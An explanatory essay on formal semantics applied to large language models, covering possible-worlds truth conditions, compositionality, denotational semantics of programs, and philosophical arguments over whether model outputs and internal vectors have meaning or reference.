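# Formal semantics for language models: whether what they say and compute can be given logical or denotational meanings

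## What formal semantics is and what a language model offers it

Formal semantics is the mathematical study of meaning. A formal semantics for a language pairs each expression with a mathematical object, called its *denotation*, and gives rules for working out the denotation of a longer expression from the denotations of its parts. Logicians and linguists write such theories for natural languages like English, and computer scientists write them for programming languages. Both groups write ⟦x⟧ for the denotation of the expression x.

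A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a computer program whose output reads like English. One can therefore ask for a semantics of its sentences, as a linguist would, or of the program, as a computer scientist would. One can also ask whether the numbers inside it have meanings. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

### Truth conditions and possible worlds

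The linguists' tradition starts from the idea that anyone who understands a sentence knows what would have to be the case for it to be true. The philosopher David Lewis required semantics to account for these truth conditions, writing in *General Semantics* (1970) that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." The tools came from logic. Gottlob Frege introduced quantifiers ("every", "some") into logic in 1879 and later distinguished what a phrase stands for from the way it picks that thing out. Alfred Tarski stated, clause by clause, when a formula of logic is true. Around 1970 Richard Montague applied the same methods to English. He took the aim of semantics to be an account of truth and entailment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011).

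Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use an example small enough to write out in full. Suppose that the only thing in question is how many cats John has, and that the answer is somewhere from zero to three. Then there are four possible worlds, w0, w1, w2 and w3, where the number is the number of cats. The denotation of a sentence is the set of worlds in which it is true:

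⟦John has at least two cats⟧ = {w2, w3}

The set can also be written as a function that returns 1 for w2 and w3 and 0 for w0 and w1. Semanticists use the set and the function interchangeably.

A sentence x entails a sentence y when y is true in every world in which x is true, that is, when ⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧. "John has at least two cats" denotes {w2, w3} and "John has at least one cat" denotes {w1, w2, w3}, so the first entails the second. The second does not entail the first, because John has only one cat in w1. A text of several sentences denotes the intersection of their sets, which contains the worlds where all of them are true. If a text says that John has at least two cats and then that he has at most two, which denotes {w0, w1, w2}, the intersection is {w2}. If the second sentence is instead "John has no cats", the intersection is empty and the text contradicts itself.

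Formal semantics uses possible worlds because if sentences simply denoted *true* or *false*, all true sentences would have the same denotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives an example from W. V. Quine. If all and only animals with hearts have kidneys, then "every animal with a heart has a heart" and "every animal with a heart has a kidney" are both true, but only the second is informative. Their truth values differ in some possible worlds, since there could have been an animal with a heart and no kidney, which would make the second sentence false.

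However, this method can give sentences with different meanings the same denotation. Every sentence that could not be false denotes the set of all worlds, whatever it is about. Lewis thought it absurd to conclude that all such sentences have the same meaning, and he treated sets of worlds (more exactly, functions from worlds, times, speakers and so on to truth values) as only part of what meanings are. The choice of worlds matters too. In the four-world example, "John has exactly three cats" and "John has at least three cats" look synonymous because both denote {w3}, but this is only because the example has no world with four cats.

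### Building a sentence from its parts

English has no longest sentence, so a semantic theory cannot simply list every sentence with its truth conditions. Frege observed that people understand sentences they have never met before, and he explained that they can construct the sense of a sentence from parts that correspond to its words. *Compositionality* is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

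In "John walks and sings", an example from the entry on Montague, "walks" denotes the set of individuals who walk, say {John, Mary}, and "sings" denotes the set of those who sing, say {John, Sue}. The rule for joining two verbs with "and" is to intersect their sets, which gives {John}. The rule for joining a name to a verb phrase is to check whether the person named belongs to the set. John does, so the sentence is true. If the walkers and singers vary from world to world, the same two rules determine the worlds in which the sentence is true. "John walks and sings" also entails "John walks", without a separate rule for that entailment, because in every world anybody in the intersection is among the walkers.

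Compositional rules apply to the way a sentence is built, which is not always clear from the string of words. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that there is one woman they all love, though no word in it is ambiguous. Montague built the sentence in two ways and gave each construction its own denotation. A language model's input and output are bare strings, so a person who assigns truth conditions to its sentences has to choose a construction first, and may choose wrongly.

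Compositionality by itself is also a weaker constraint than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians have shown that any language has some compositional semantics if one allows a strange enough syntax or set of meanings. The principle substantially constrains a theory only when the grammar and the denotations must also meet other requirements.

### What programs denote

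In 1969 the logician Dana Scott suggested giving programming languages a semantics in Tarski's manner (Jung, 2014, *Teaching Denotational Semantics*). Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, explained the idea using the difference between a numeral and a number. The binary numeral 101 is a string of marks that denotes the number five. Writing a 0 at the end of a numeral doubles the number it denotes, and writing a 1 doubles the number and adds one. So 1 denotes one, 10 denotes two and 101 denotes five. The numeral 00101 also denotes five, and we need the numbers, not only the marks, to explain why 101 and 00101 are equivalent.

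A command in a program does not stand for a number. It changes things. What it changes is the *state*, meaning the current contents of the program's variables, and so its denotation is a function from states to states. Here is a two-line program:

```
X := X + 1
Y := X + X
```

An *operational semantics* gives its meaning by rules for running it. Start with X = 2 and Y = 0. The first line leads to X = 3, Y = 0, and the second to X = 3, Y = 6. A *denotational semantics* assigns each line a function and composes the functions. Writing a state as a pair (x, y), the first line denotes the function that takes (x, y) to (x + 1, y), and the second the function that takes (x, y) to (x, 2x). Apply one after the other and the program as a whole denotes

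(x, y) ↦ (x + 1, 2x + 2)

This covers every starting state at once and leaves out the intermediate steps. The program `Y := X + X + 2` followed by `X := X + 1` goes through different intermediate states but denotes the same function.

Loops are harder because a loop is equivalent to "do the body once, then do the loop", so it appears in its own definition. Pitts (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics*, works through a loop that multiplies Y by X and lowers X by one for as long as X is above zero. The construction starts with a function that has no value for any input. Substituting this function for the loop inside the definition gives a function that is correct for starting states in which X is zero or less. Substituting that new function gives one that is also correct for X = 1, then the next is correct for X = 2, and so on. The union of all these functions, the *least fixed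 point*, is the loop's denotation, and for positive x it takes (x, y) to (0, x! · y). A loop that never stops denotes the function with no values. Pitts therefore takes commands to denote *partial* functions, which may lack a value for some inputs.

When one account of a program describes how it runs and another describes what it denotes, someone has to show that the two agree. In *Adequacy and its consequences* (2002), a University of Edinburgh course note, John Longley calls a denotational semantics *adequate* when, for every program P, state σ and result R, running P from σ gives R if and only if ⟦P⟧(σ) = R. Some authors use the word more narrowly. The University of Cambridge's *Relating Denotational and Operational Semantics* calls the implication from running to denotation *soundness* and uses "adequacy" only for the converse, for programs whose results are numbers or truth values.

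The proof is worth the work because, if a semantics is adequate and compositional, two pieces of program with the same denotation can replace each other inside any larger program without changing its results. We therefore know that the two short programs above are interchangeable without testing them in every setting. Anyone who proposes denotations for a language model should likewise identify some behaviour that can be observed without assuming the denotations are right, and state how the denotations should correspond to it.

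### What a language model is

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Most of this description comes from *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024).

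The probabilities for single tokens fix the probability of any longer *continuation*, a text that may follow the given one, because one multiplies them along the way:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a model gives "cats" a probability of 0.2 after "John has two", and a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "John has two cats". The continuation "cats." then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats these conditional probabilities as the model's native output. They measure how likely words are to come next, not how likely the resulting sentence is to be true.

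The model computes *internal states* as it turns tokens into probabilities. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through many layers, each of which recomputes them, taking the other tokens into account. In Schüle's example, the word "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and a different one in "theatrical play".

Ordinary software around the model stores the conversation, runs the sampling loop, and in many products passes the model's output to search engines or other programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for such software, in which the model is an outside source of sampled responses.

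### Three things to interpret

A formal semantics for a language model can assign meanings to the sentences the model outputs, the vectors it computes internally, or the whole system, treated as a program.

Truth conditions apply naturally to a model's output sentences. If a model produces "John has at least two cats", a reader of English can assign it the set of worlds {w2, w3}, as they would any other English sentence. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) strictly separates the outputs, which are sequences of tokens, from the possible worlds in which claims hold or fail. Whether the reader is right to assign such a set is disputed, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the negative side, as its title indicates. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) defines denotations for the messages that parts of an AI system exchange, and leaves a message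 without one if it matches no item in the application's domain or matches several. Even a message that has a denotation may be unsupported or out of date.

Researchers who interpret a model's internal states risk mistaking translation for interpretation. Lewis criticized linguists who explained the meaning of a sentence by rewriting it in a technical notation, which he nicknamed "Markerese". He objected that someone can know the Markerese version of an English sentence without knowing when the sentence is true, and that a translation into Latin would do as well. A vector is likewise just another notation until somebody states what condition in the world goes with it. Showing that the vector and the condition vary together is not enough either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a researcher may be able to read information off a model's states that the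 model doesn't use, and that different models may have similarly arranged states although they respond to different properties of the input.

Hardly anyone would dispute that a language model, as a program, has a denotation. With its learned numbers fixed, it is a function from sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the next token. When the sampling loop is included, the system maps a prompt to a distribution over the texts that may result. This is a semantics in Scott and Strachey's sense, and it is the right one for some questions about behaviour, such as how likely a given text is. But it doesn't give the meanings of the sentences the model processes. In this semantics, "John has at least two cats" is just a sequence of tokens, with no set of worlds assigned to it.

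### Semantics and metasemantics

Two people who agree that "John has at least two cats" denotes {w2, w3} can still disagree about why it does. Lewis separated describing a language, as a system that links symbols to aspects of the world, from describing the facts that make it the language some population uses. He warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics." Philosophers now call the study of the second topic *metasemantics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two anthropologists, one who records a community's table manners and one who asks how any set of rules comes to be a community's manners.

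The metasemantic question is easy for the two-line program, because the designers of the programming language decided what `:=` does. It is hard for English, and most answers appeal to what speakers intend, believe or do. It is harder still for a language model, because there are several candidates for the relevant facts, including how human authors used the words in the training text, the developers' purposes, the conventions of the people who read the output, and the workings of the network. Someone could write down correct truth conditions for all of a model's sentences, and so have a semantics for English, without answering this question or saying anything about the model.

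### A checklist for any proposed semantics

1. **What is the object of interpretation?** It may be output sentences, internal states or the system as a program. Evidence about one of them does not carry over to another without an argument.
2. **What are the denotations?** Sets of worlds, functions on states and probability distributions are all possible answers. More symbols, or more vectors, are only a translation.
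3. **Is the mapping compositional?** If so, the rules should be few, and they should give correct results for expressions that nobody consulted when writing them. Some compositional mapping always exists, so its mere existence is no achievement.
4. **What facts fix it?** There should be a reason why the expression has this denotation and not a rival one that fits the same data.
5. **What observation would refute it?** For a program, one run that ends in the wrong state is enough. For truth conditions, it would be a competent speaker who describes a world outside ⟦x⟧ and correctly calls x true there. For an internal state that supposedly stands for the number of John's cats, it would be an experiment in which researchers change the state and the model's answers about the cats stay the same.

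## Whether a model's sentences have truth conditions

Linguists who write a semantics for English can leave the metasemantic question aside, because nobody seriously doubts that English speakers mean something by their sentences. Anyone who applies the same semantics to a language model has to address it. If the model's output has no meaning, then ⟦John has at least two cats⟧ = {w2, w3} is still a correct statement about English, but it doesn't apply to that output.

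*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, discusses two cases that mark out the range of possible answers. In the first, an ant crawling in the sand leaves a trail that happens to look like an English sentence. Because of how it came about, the trail means nothing. In the second, a photocopier reproduces Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The copy means what Carson meant, although neither the photocopier nor the ant understands English. A model's output resembles the trail in that usually no author had that particular sentence in mind, but it also resembles the photocopy in that the model got its words from human writing.

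### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the ant is the better comparison. Their argument runs:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models have no such attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

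They treat propositions, the things that sentences express, as sets of possible worlds. So they conclude, in effect, that a model's output doesn't denote any set of worlds. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples involving a speaker called Sita. Suppose she sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, and on their reading her sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped to settle what "bat" meant, even though every listener reasonably understood it otherwise. They allow that Sita may sometimes rely on someone else's intention.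 If she overhears the sentence, doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, and reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", the meaning of her report still depends on an intention, but it is the first speaker's.

Pronouns can give a sentence more readings. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" may be Maya or Sita, and so may "her", which gives four readings. In the most natural one, Maya is wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to see far, we can easily read the second sentence as being about Sita. All four readings remain possible even if a model, because it cannot point at anybody, can use a pronoun only for someone the text has already mentioned.

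"Malik is quite tall" leaves out whom he is being compared with. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, he is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. Sita, who babysits him, means that he is tall for his age, which is true. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car's storage space in British English, so Sita's intention has to determine which variety she is speaking. But her intention isn't enough by itself. She can't say this to Canadians in Toronto and mean a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

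Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use the last case to extend their argument from ambiguous words to all words. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and they hold that a speaker's attitudes must tie the marks to the conventions of one. Their argument depends more on this step than on the examples. In each example, the conventions of English already limit the word to a few candidate meanings, even without the speaker's intention. One might conclude that a model's sentence about the boot is indeterminate between two sets of worlds rather than meaningless. To resist this conclusion, they need the claim that nothing makes the string English without an intention. Opponents who think that something else, such as a history of use, could make it English can challenge the first premise here.

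Another objection is that speakers rarely form such intentions. A child can talk without having the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes are *implicit*: they show in behaviour even if the speaker cannot put them into words. Sita has two concepts that correspond to the word "bat", one for the mammal and one for the equipment. Her implicit beliefs about the word consist in this correspondence, and her implicit intention consists in a thought containing one of the two concepts causing her to speak. This account makes the first premise easier to accept but the second harder to defend, since a machine could conceivably have an internal state with the right causal role.

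Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that current models don't. First, tokens often fail to match words or other meaningful units. Byte pair encoding, a common way to choose tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur most often, so "ee" is likely to become a token in English and "aa" is not. Second, "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of the vector a model starts from, but later layers adjust it to the context, and experiments are needed to find out whether they separate the two senses. Third, engineers train the same kind of network on images, brain scans and proteins, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing in the vectors identifies the input as language. One could make a similar point about a neuron, which receives the same kind of electrical signal whether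 the source is speech or birdsong.

The way a model produces an answer gives Hattiangadi and Schoubye a better reason. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, she interprets the question, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and puts this into words. She could have chosen other words with the same meaning. A model samples from tokens that need not have any meaning in common, and it may answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has implicit beliefs at all, they are about correlations between tokens, because developers train it to predict tokens. This relies on the disputed assumption that a system can't come to represent anything beyond what its training target specifies.

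If the argument is sound, one has to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. Somebody who comes across the ant's trail automatically pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, which gives it what they call *ersatz meaning*. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But a user who takes it to mean the animal gains a true belief, while one who takes it to mean the sports equipment gets an obvious falsehood. Readers should therefore choose the interpretation from which they can expect to learn most. A user who chose the other interpretation would not have misunderstood the chatbot, because it had no communicative intention.

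### Words with a history

Externalists think the first premise requires too much of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue this with an example that Ostertag (2025) retells in *Language Models and Externalism*. Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Giuseppe Peano, a mathematician he could not identify and about whom he believes nothing else. Luke can refer to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through the article and earlier speakers, to Peano himself.

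A model also gets the name "Peano" from people who used it to refer to Peano. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a model's inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the principle behind this answer *weak deference*. Under this principle, a person or machine that picks up a word by interacting with a community thereby uses it with the meaning it has had there. If the principle is true, the first premise is false.

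Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), which was written before the chatbot boom and does not explicitly discuss large language models. They warn against assuming that theories of human reference apply to machines, and they propose a principle that does not mention attitudes. Under this principle, a system can denote an object if that object is the main causal source of a body of information the system received in training. Much of the information may be false, as Luke's is, as long as it came from Peano.

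Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this principle on the name "Muhammad". Millions of people have the name, so what a model associates with it may have no main source. If the main source is the famous boxer, the principle implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to any rule that permanently assigns a name one referent. Cappelen and Dever could avoid it by also counting information in the prompt, which presumably includes the customer's details, but their principle covers only training. A further objection is that effects don't in general represent their causes, so a causal link between Peano and a vector isn't enough to make the vector stand for him.

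According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Steffen Koch (2025) defends the narrower claim that a model's words inherit reference from its training data at least when they are proper names or "paradigm terms", general words whose reference goes back to standard samples. Rhee accepts that such inheritance may connect a word to a thing, but argues that it doesn't explain how a model selects the relevant associations in context, as when it distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas.

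Even if externalists are right about "Peano", the word "bat" has two histories in English, and the history of "she" does not lead to Maya in particular. An externalist who wants truth conditions for whole sentences therefore also needs an account of how context determines the reading.

### The aardvark called Napoleon

Saul Kripke, who developed the causal-historical picture of names, thought that a name's reference depends on speakers' intentions as well as its history. On his account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Suppose that a man hears people use the name "Napoleon" for the emperor and gives it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain connects his use to the emperor, but he refers to the aardvark because he lacks this *deferential intention*. Requiring such an intention brings back the first premise in a weaker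 form.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this point and reply that if reference requires such an intention, the intention must be minimal. Many speakers could not state it, and it can only be an intention to take part in a linguistic community, not to refer to whoever fits some description. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none against it either.

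Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a speaker's general intention to talk as others do does not decide between the four readings of the sentence about the glasses; only a specific intention does. They also point out that the implicit attitudes they require are undemanding too. Luke defers without thinking about it, because he acquired a concept of Peano from the article and this concept explains why he says "Peano". If he later gave the name to an aardvark, he would acquire a second concept, which would explain what he says about his pet. They maintain that models have no such concepts.

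Ostertag argues that a word's history could not fix its reference even for humans. Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O. "Water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. If no one on either planet knows any chemistry, the speakers' beliefs can't explain the difference, but the word's history can, because it involves H₂O here and XYZ there. Ostertag accepts that this explains why our word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But he argues that it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Explaining why one thing is so rather than another requires citing a difference between them, and every historical encounter with H₂O was also an encounter with oxygen.

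Adding that speakers defer to chemists doesn't repair the account, because chemists don't use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. A chemist who asks for warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, but one who is studying how isotopes affect reaction rates may not. The account therefore has to specify which uses determine what the word refers to, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can do this without mentioning the beliefs and abilities that this simple externalism leaves out.

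An externalist could reply that human speakers have already settled what "water" refers to, with whatever intentions that required, and that a model only has to inherit this reference. The reply seems reasonable, but an externalist who gives it concedes that history alone does not fix reference, and still has to answer Kripke's question of what inheriting requires.

Cappelen and Dever reject the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen can also reject it if a history of use is enough to inherit a reference. If Kripke is right that it isn't, they must instead reject the second premise and credit models with a light intention to go along with the community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye must reject weak deference and hold that when Luke and a model repeat the same sentence from the same article, only Luke has said something false.

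### Meaning as a role in inference

All these authors assume that meaning connects words with things in the world. *Inferentialists* start from the connections between sentences. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply a related view, conceptual role semantics, to language models, and it works best for words like "and", which don't refer to anything. The meaning of "and" comes from two rules:

- from A and B, taken separately, infer "A and B"
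- from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B

To mean *and* by a word is to be disposed to use it according to these rules. If a model's outputs conform to them, its "and" means the same as ours.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare this with an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The gate has the structure of conjunction, but its 1s and 0s may be high and low voltages that express nothing. An engineer who lets 0 stand for true and 1 for false can read the same gate as computing "or". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a word with this structure means *and* only if the expressions it joins already express propositions, and that a model's expressions don't. The objection therefore relies on their original argument. An inferentialist will say that sentences come to express propositions through their roles in inference, and will want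 to consider "and" together with the thousands of other words a model connects it with, since a single gate has no comparable connections.

*Why machines do not understand* (2023), a response to earlier work by Anders Søgaard, raises a more sweeping objection. It argues that relations between words result from the use of language about reality among humans, but are "just syntax" in a machine. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Søgaard suspects that this dispute is largely about where syntax ends. A system can infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle only if it has the information that cars are vehicles. It can't have memorised all such inferences, since most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. One may call this information syntactic, but it supports inference, which is what inferentialists care about.

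Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, adopt the inferentialism of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the norms of inference among language users. Because Brandom puts public norms before mental content, they think they can stay neutral about whether models have intentions. They also reject truth-conditional semantics for models. They argue that a model generates sentences independently of their truth conditions, so a truth-conditional semanticist would have to call its language meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think a truth-conditional semanticist should call the outputs meaningless, but they keep the theory and accept this conclusion.

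In place of truth as correspondence with the world, Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory, which they base partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form of training, people first compare alternative responses to the same prompt x. Developers then train a second network, the reward model r, to score the preferred response y_w above the rejected one y_l. They do this by minimising

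−E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here E is the average over the comparisons, and σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, while limiting how far it moves from the original model.

This training connects a model's outputs with human norms, but the formula is the same whether people prefer a response because it is true or because it sounds right. Someone checking a model's statement about John's cats wants to know how many cats John has, and the raters may all be wrong about that.

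### Grounding vectors in the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for a connection between a language model and the world that requires neither a speaker's intentions nor a reader's interpretation. They begin with a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad, in which a system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, but every entry leads only to more Chinese. A language model seems to be in the same position, with numbers in place of Chinese. The *vector grounding problem* is the question of how a model's vectors, which it manipulates according to their numerical values, could refer to anything in the world without an outside interpreter to assign them a reference.

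People have used "grounding" for at least five kinds of connection, which Rhee lists as a representation's connection with what it refers to, with perception and movement, with other words, with a conversation partner's understanding, and with stored knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the first, *referential grounding*, bears on the problem. An internal state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, through a causal connection that may be indirect, and some process must have selected it for carrying this information, so that doing so is its function. The second condition allows for mistakes. A state whose function is to indicate that John has cats misrepresents the situation if it occurs when he has none.

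Fine-tuning and pre-training might each do the selecting. When developers fine-tune a model on people's preferences and people prefer factually correct answers, training favours internal states that track the facts. Pre-training on text alone might have a similar effect in limited domains, where good predictions depend on tracking what the text is about. On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to have grounded states, and having one wouldn't be enough. Schüle is more sceptical about fine-tuning, which he thinks controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations. The argument shows only that models can have grounded states. To show that a particular model has one about John's cats, researchers would have to find it and show that training selected it for tracking them.

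Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand or intend anything. On their view, outputs get their meaning from the internal states that cause them, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is false. The two views are closer than they seem, though, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye count a thought's role in causing speech as an implicit intention, and a grounded state that causes an output has a very similar role. If researchers found such states, defenders of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument would have to explain what else an implicit intention needs.

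### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard divides the debate into whether models have *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and whether they have *referential semantics*, which concerns relations between text and the world. Those who believe models have referential semantics disagree about its source. Some point to internal sources, such as a model of the world that the network has built up in its vectors, and others to external ones, such as the training data and the people who train the system. Patrick Butlin (2021) is among those who restrict reference to chatbots, because chatbots depend on what people tell them in conversation. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist standpoint and, according to Søgaard, accept the externalist account only for certain parts of speech.

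| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| 2. Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3. Internal reference | Yes | Yes, from a world model inside the network | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4. External reference | Yes | Yes, from chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
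| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Only with training on human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6. Both sources | Yes | Yes, from internal and external causes | Søgaard |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye belong in the first row. The fifth row doesn't quite fit Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think pre-training may sometimes be enough.

Søgaard chooses between positions 2 and 3 by pointing to experiments in which researchers extracted bilingual dictionaries without translated examples, by finding a mapping that fit the arrangement of word vectors in one language to the arrangement in the other. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to one another within a language. But a mapping from English vectors to German ones connects text with text. Søgaard calls this *weak* referential semantics, which relates words to some representation of the world, while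 *strong* referential semantics relates them to the world itself. Weak reference gives a sentence truth conditions only if the other representation is about the world.

Søgaard argues against position 5 by imagining a model so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes nothing. The fine-tuned chatbot has the same parameters as the original, but on this view only the chatbot's words refer. If people then copy both, the words of only some of these identical copies refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. Externalists may not, because they already accept a similar conclusion about Twin Earth, where internally identical speakers refer to different liquids.

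He objects that position 4 is too permissive. Suppose two models train on the same text, which includes one sentence about Benny slamming a door. Both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates "door" with slamming and the other because it associates "door" with Benny. Their histories are the same, so an externalist has no reason to think that one understands better. This is a fair objection to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen asked whether the word refers, and Luke's "Peano" refers although he understands almost nothing about Peano.

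Søgaard finds only weak reasons to prefer position 4 to position 3 and proposes combining the two positions. The structure of a model's vectors might fix the reference of colour words, while chains of communication might fix the reference of proper names. This is more plausible than a single mechanism for every word. However, it explains only how words refer, and does not explain what determines which reading is meant when a sentence has four.

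### Who settles an ambiguous output

Suppose a chatbot outputs "There is something in the boot" to a user in Toronto. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, no reading is correct. They think the user should pick the most useful one, and that two users who pick differently don't disagree about what the chatbot meant. An externalist looks at the history of the word "boot", finds one British history and one Canadian, and has to appeal to the conversation to choose between them. An inferentialist looks at what follows, so if the chatbot then tells the user to open the car, that is evidence for the British sense.

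If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right and the output came from a grounded internal state, that state determines what the output means. They note that users could then misinterpret a model much as people misinterpret each other. The most natural reading might be wrong, and one would have to examine the model to find out what the output meant.

Some purposes don't require resolving any of this. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) studies how machine-generated text changes the language of a community, which requires assuming only that people treat the text as meaningful. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them needs only the same assumption. She can adopt an interpretation that assigns each sentence a set of possible worlds, and check whether the actual world is in the set. If it isn't, customers who read the sentence that way will come to believe something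 false, whatever the chatbot meant, if anything. But she would need one of the disputed theories to say that the model asserted a falsehood or contradicted itself.

She also can't choose interpretations in the way that Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend to readers. They prefer the animal reading of "bat" partly because the other reading makes the chatbot's answer obviously false. A checker who always prefers readings on which the output is true will pass almost everything. She should settle the admissible readings before she looks at the facts. If R is the set of admissible readings and ⟦s⟧ᵣ is the set of worlds in which the sentence s is true on reading r, she can then apply a lenient test or a strict one:

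- lenient: the actual world is in ⟦s⟧ᵣ for at least one r in R
- strict: the actual world is in ⟦s⟧ᵣ for every r in R

Suppose Maya was wearing her own red glasses and Sita was wearing none. "She was wearing her red glasses" passes the lenient test, but a customer may still form a false belief about Sita. The sentence fails the strict test, which it could pass only if both women were wearing both pairs. The checker would do better to replace it with "Maya was wearing her own red glasses", check the new sentence, and show that to the customer.

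## What text alone can and cannot fix about meaning

A language model learns mostly from text, which raises the question of how much even a perfect learner could work out about meaning from unlimited text. The best-known arguments and theorems on this appear to conflict, partly because they use "meaning" in different senses.

### The octopus and the Java code

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By *form* they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the purposes people use expressions for. These purposes concern something outside language. In their view, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. They also recognise conventional meanings, which stay constant across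 uses. These too must connect with something outside language, for example through a way of testing them for truth against a model of the world.

The main thought experiment in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) involves two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

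Bender and Koller claim that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and that its ignorance will eventually show in its replies. The second claim looks much weaker now. They put the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no sensible answer. They also thought no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Current chatbots handle both easily, which means that good replies are poor evidence about whether a system has learned meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. This doesn't refute their argument, because they restrict it to systems that learn only by predicting strings, and developers now also train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

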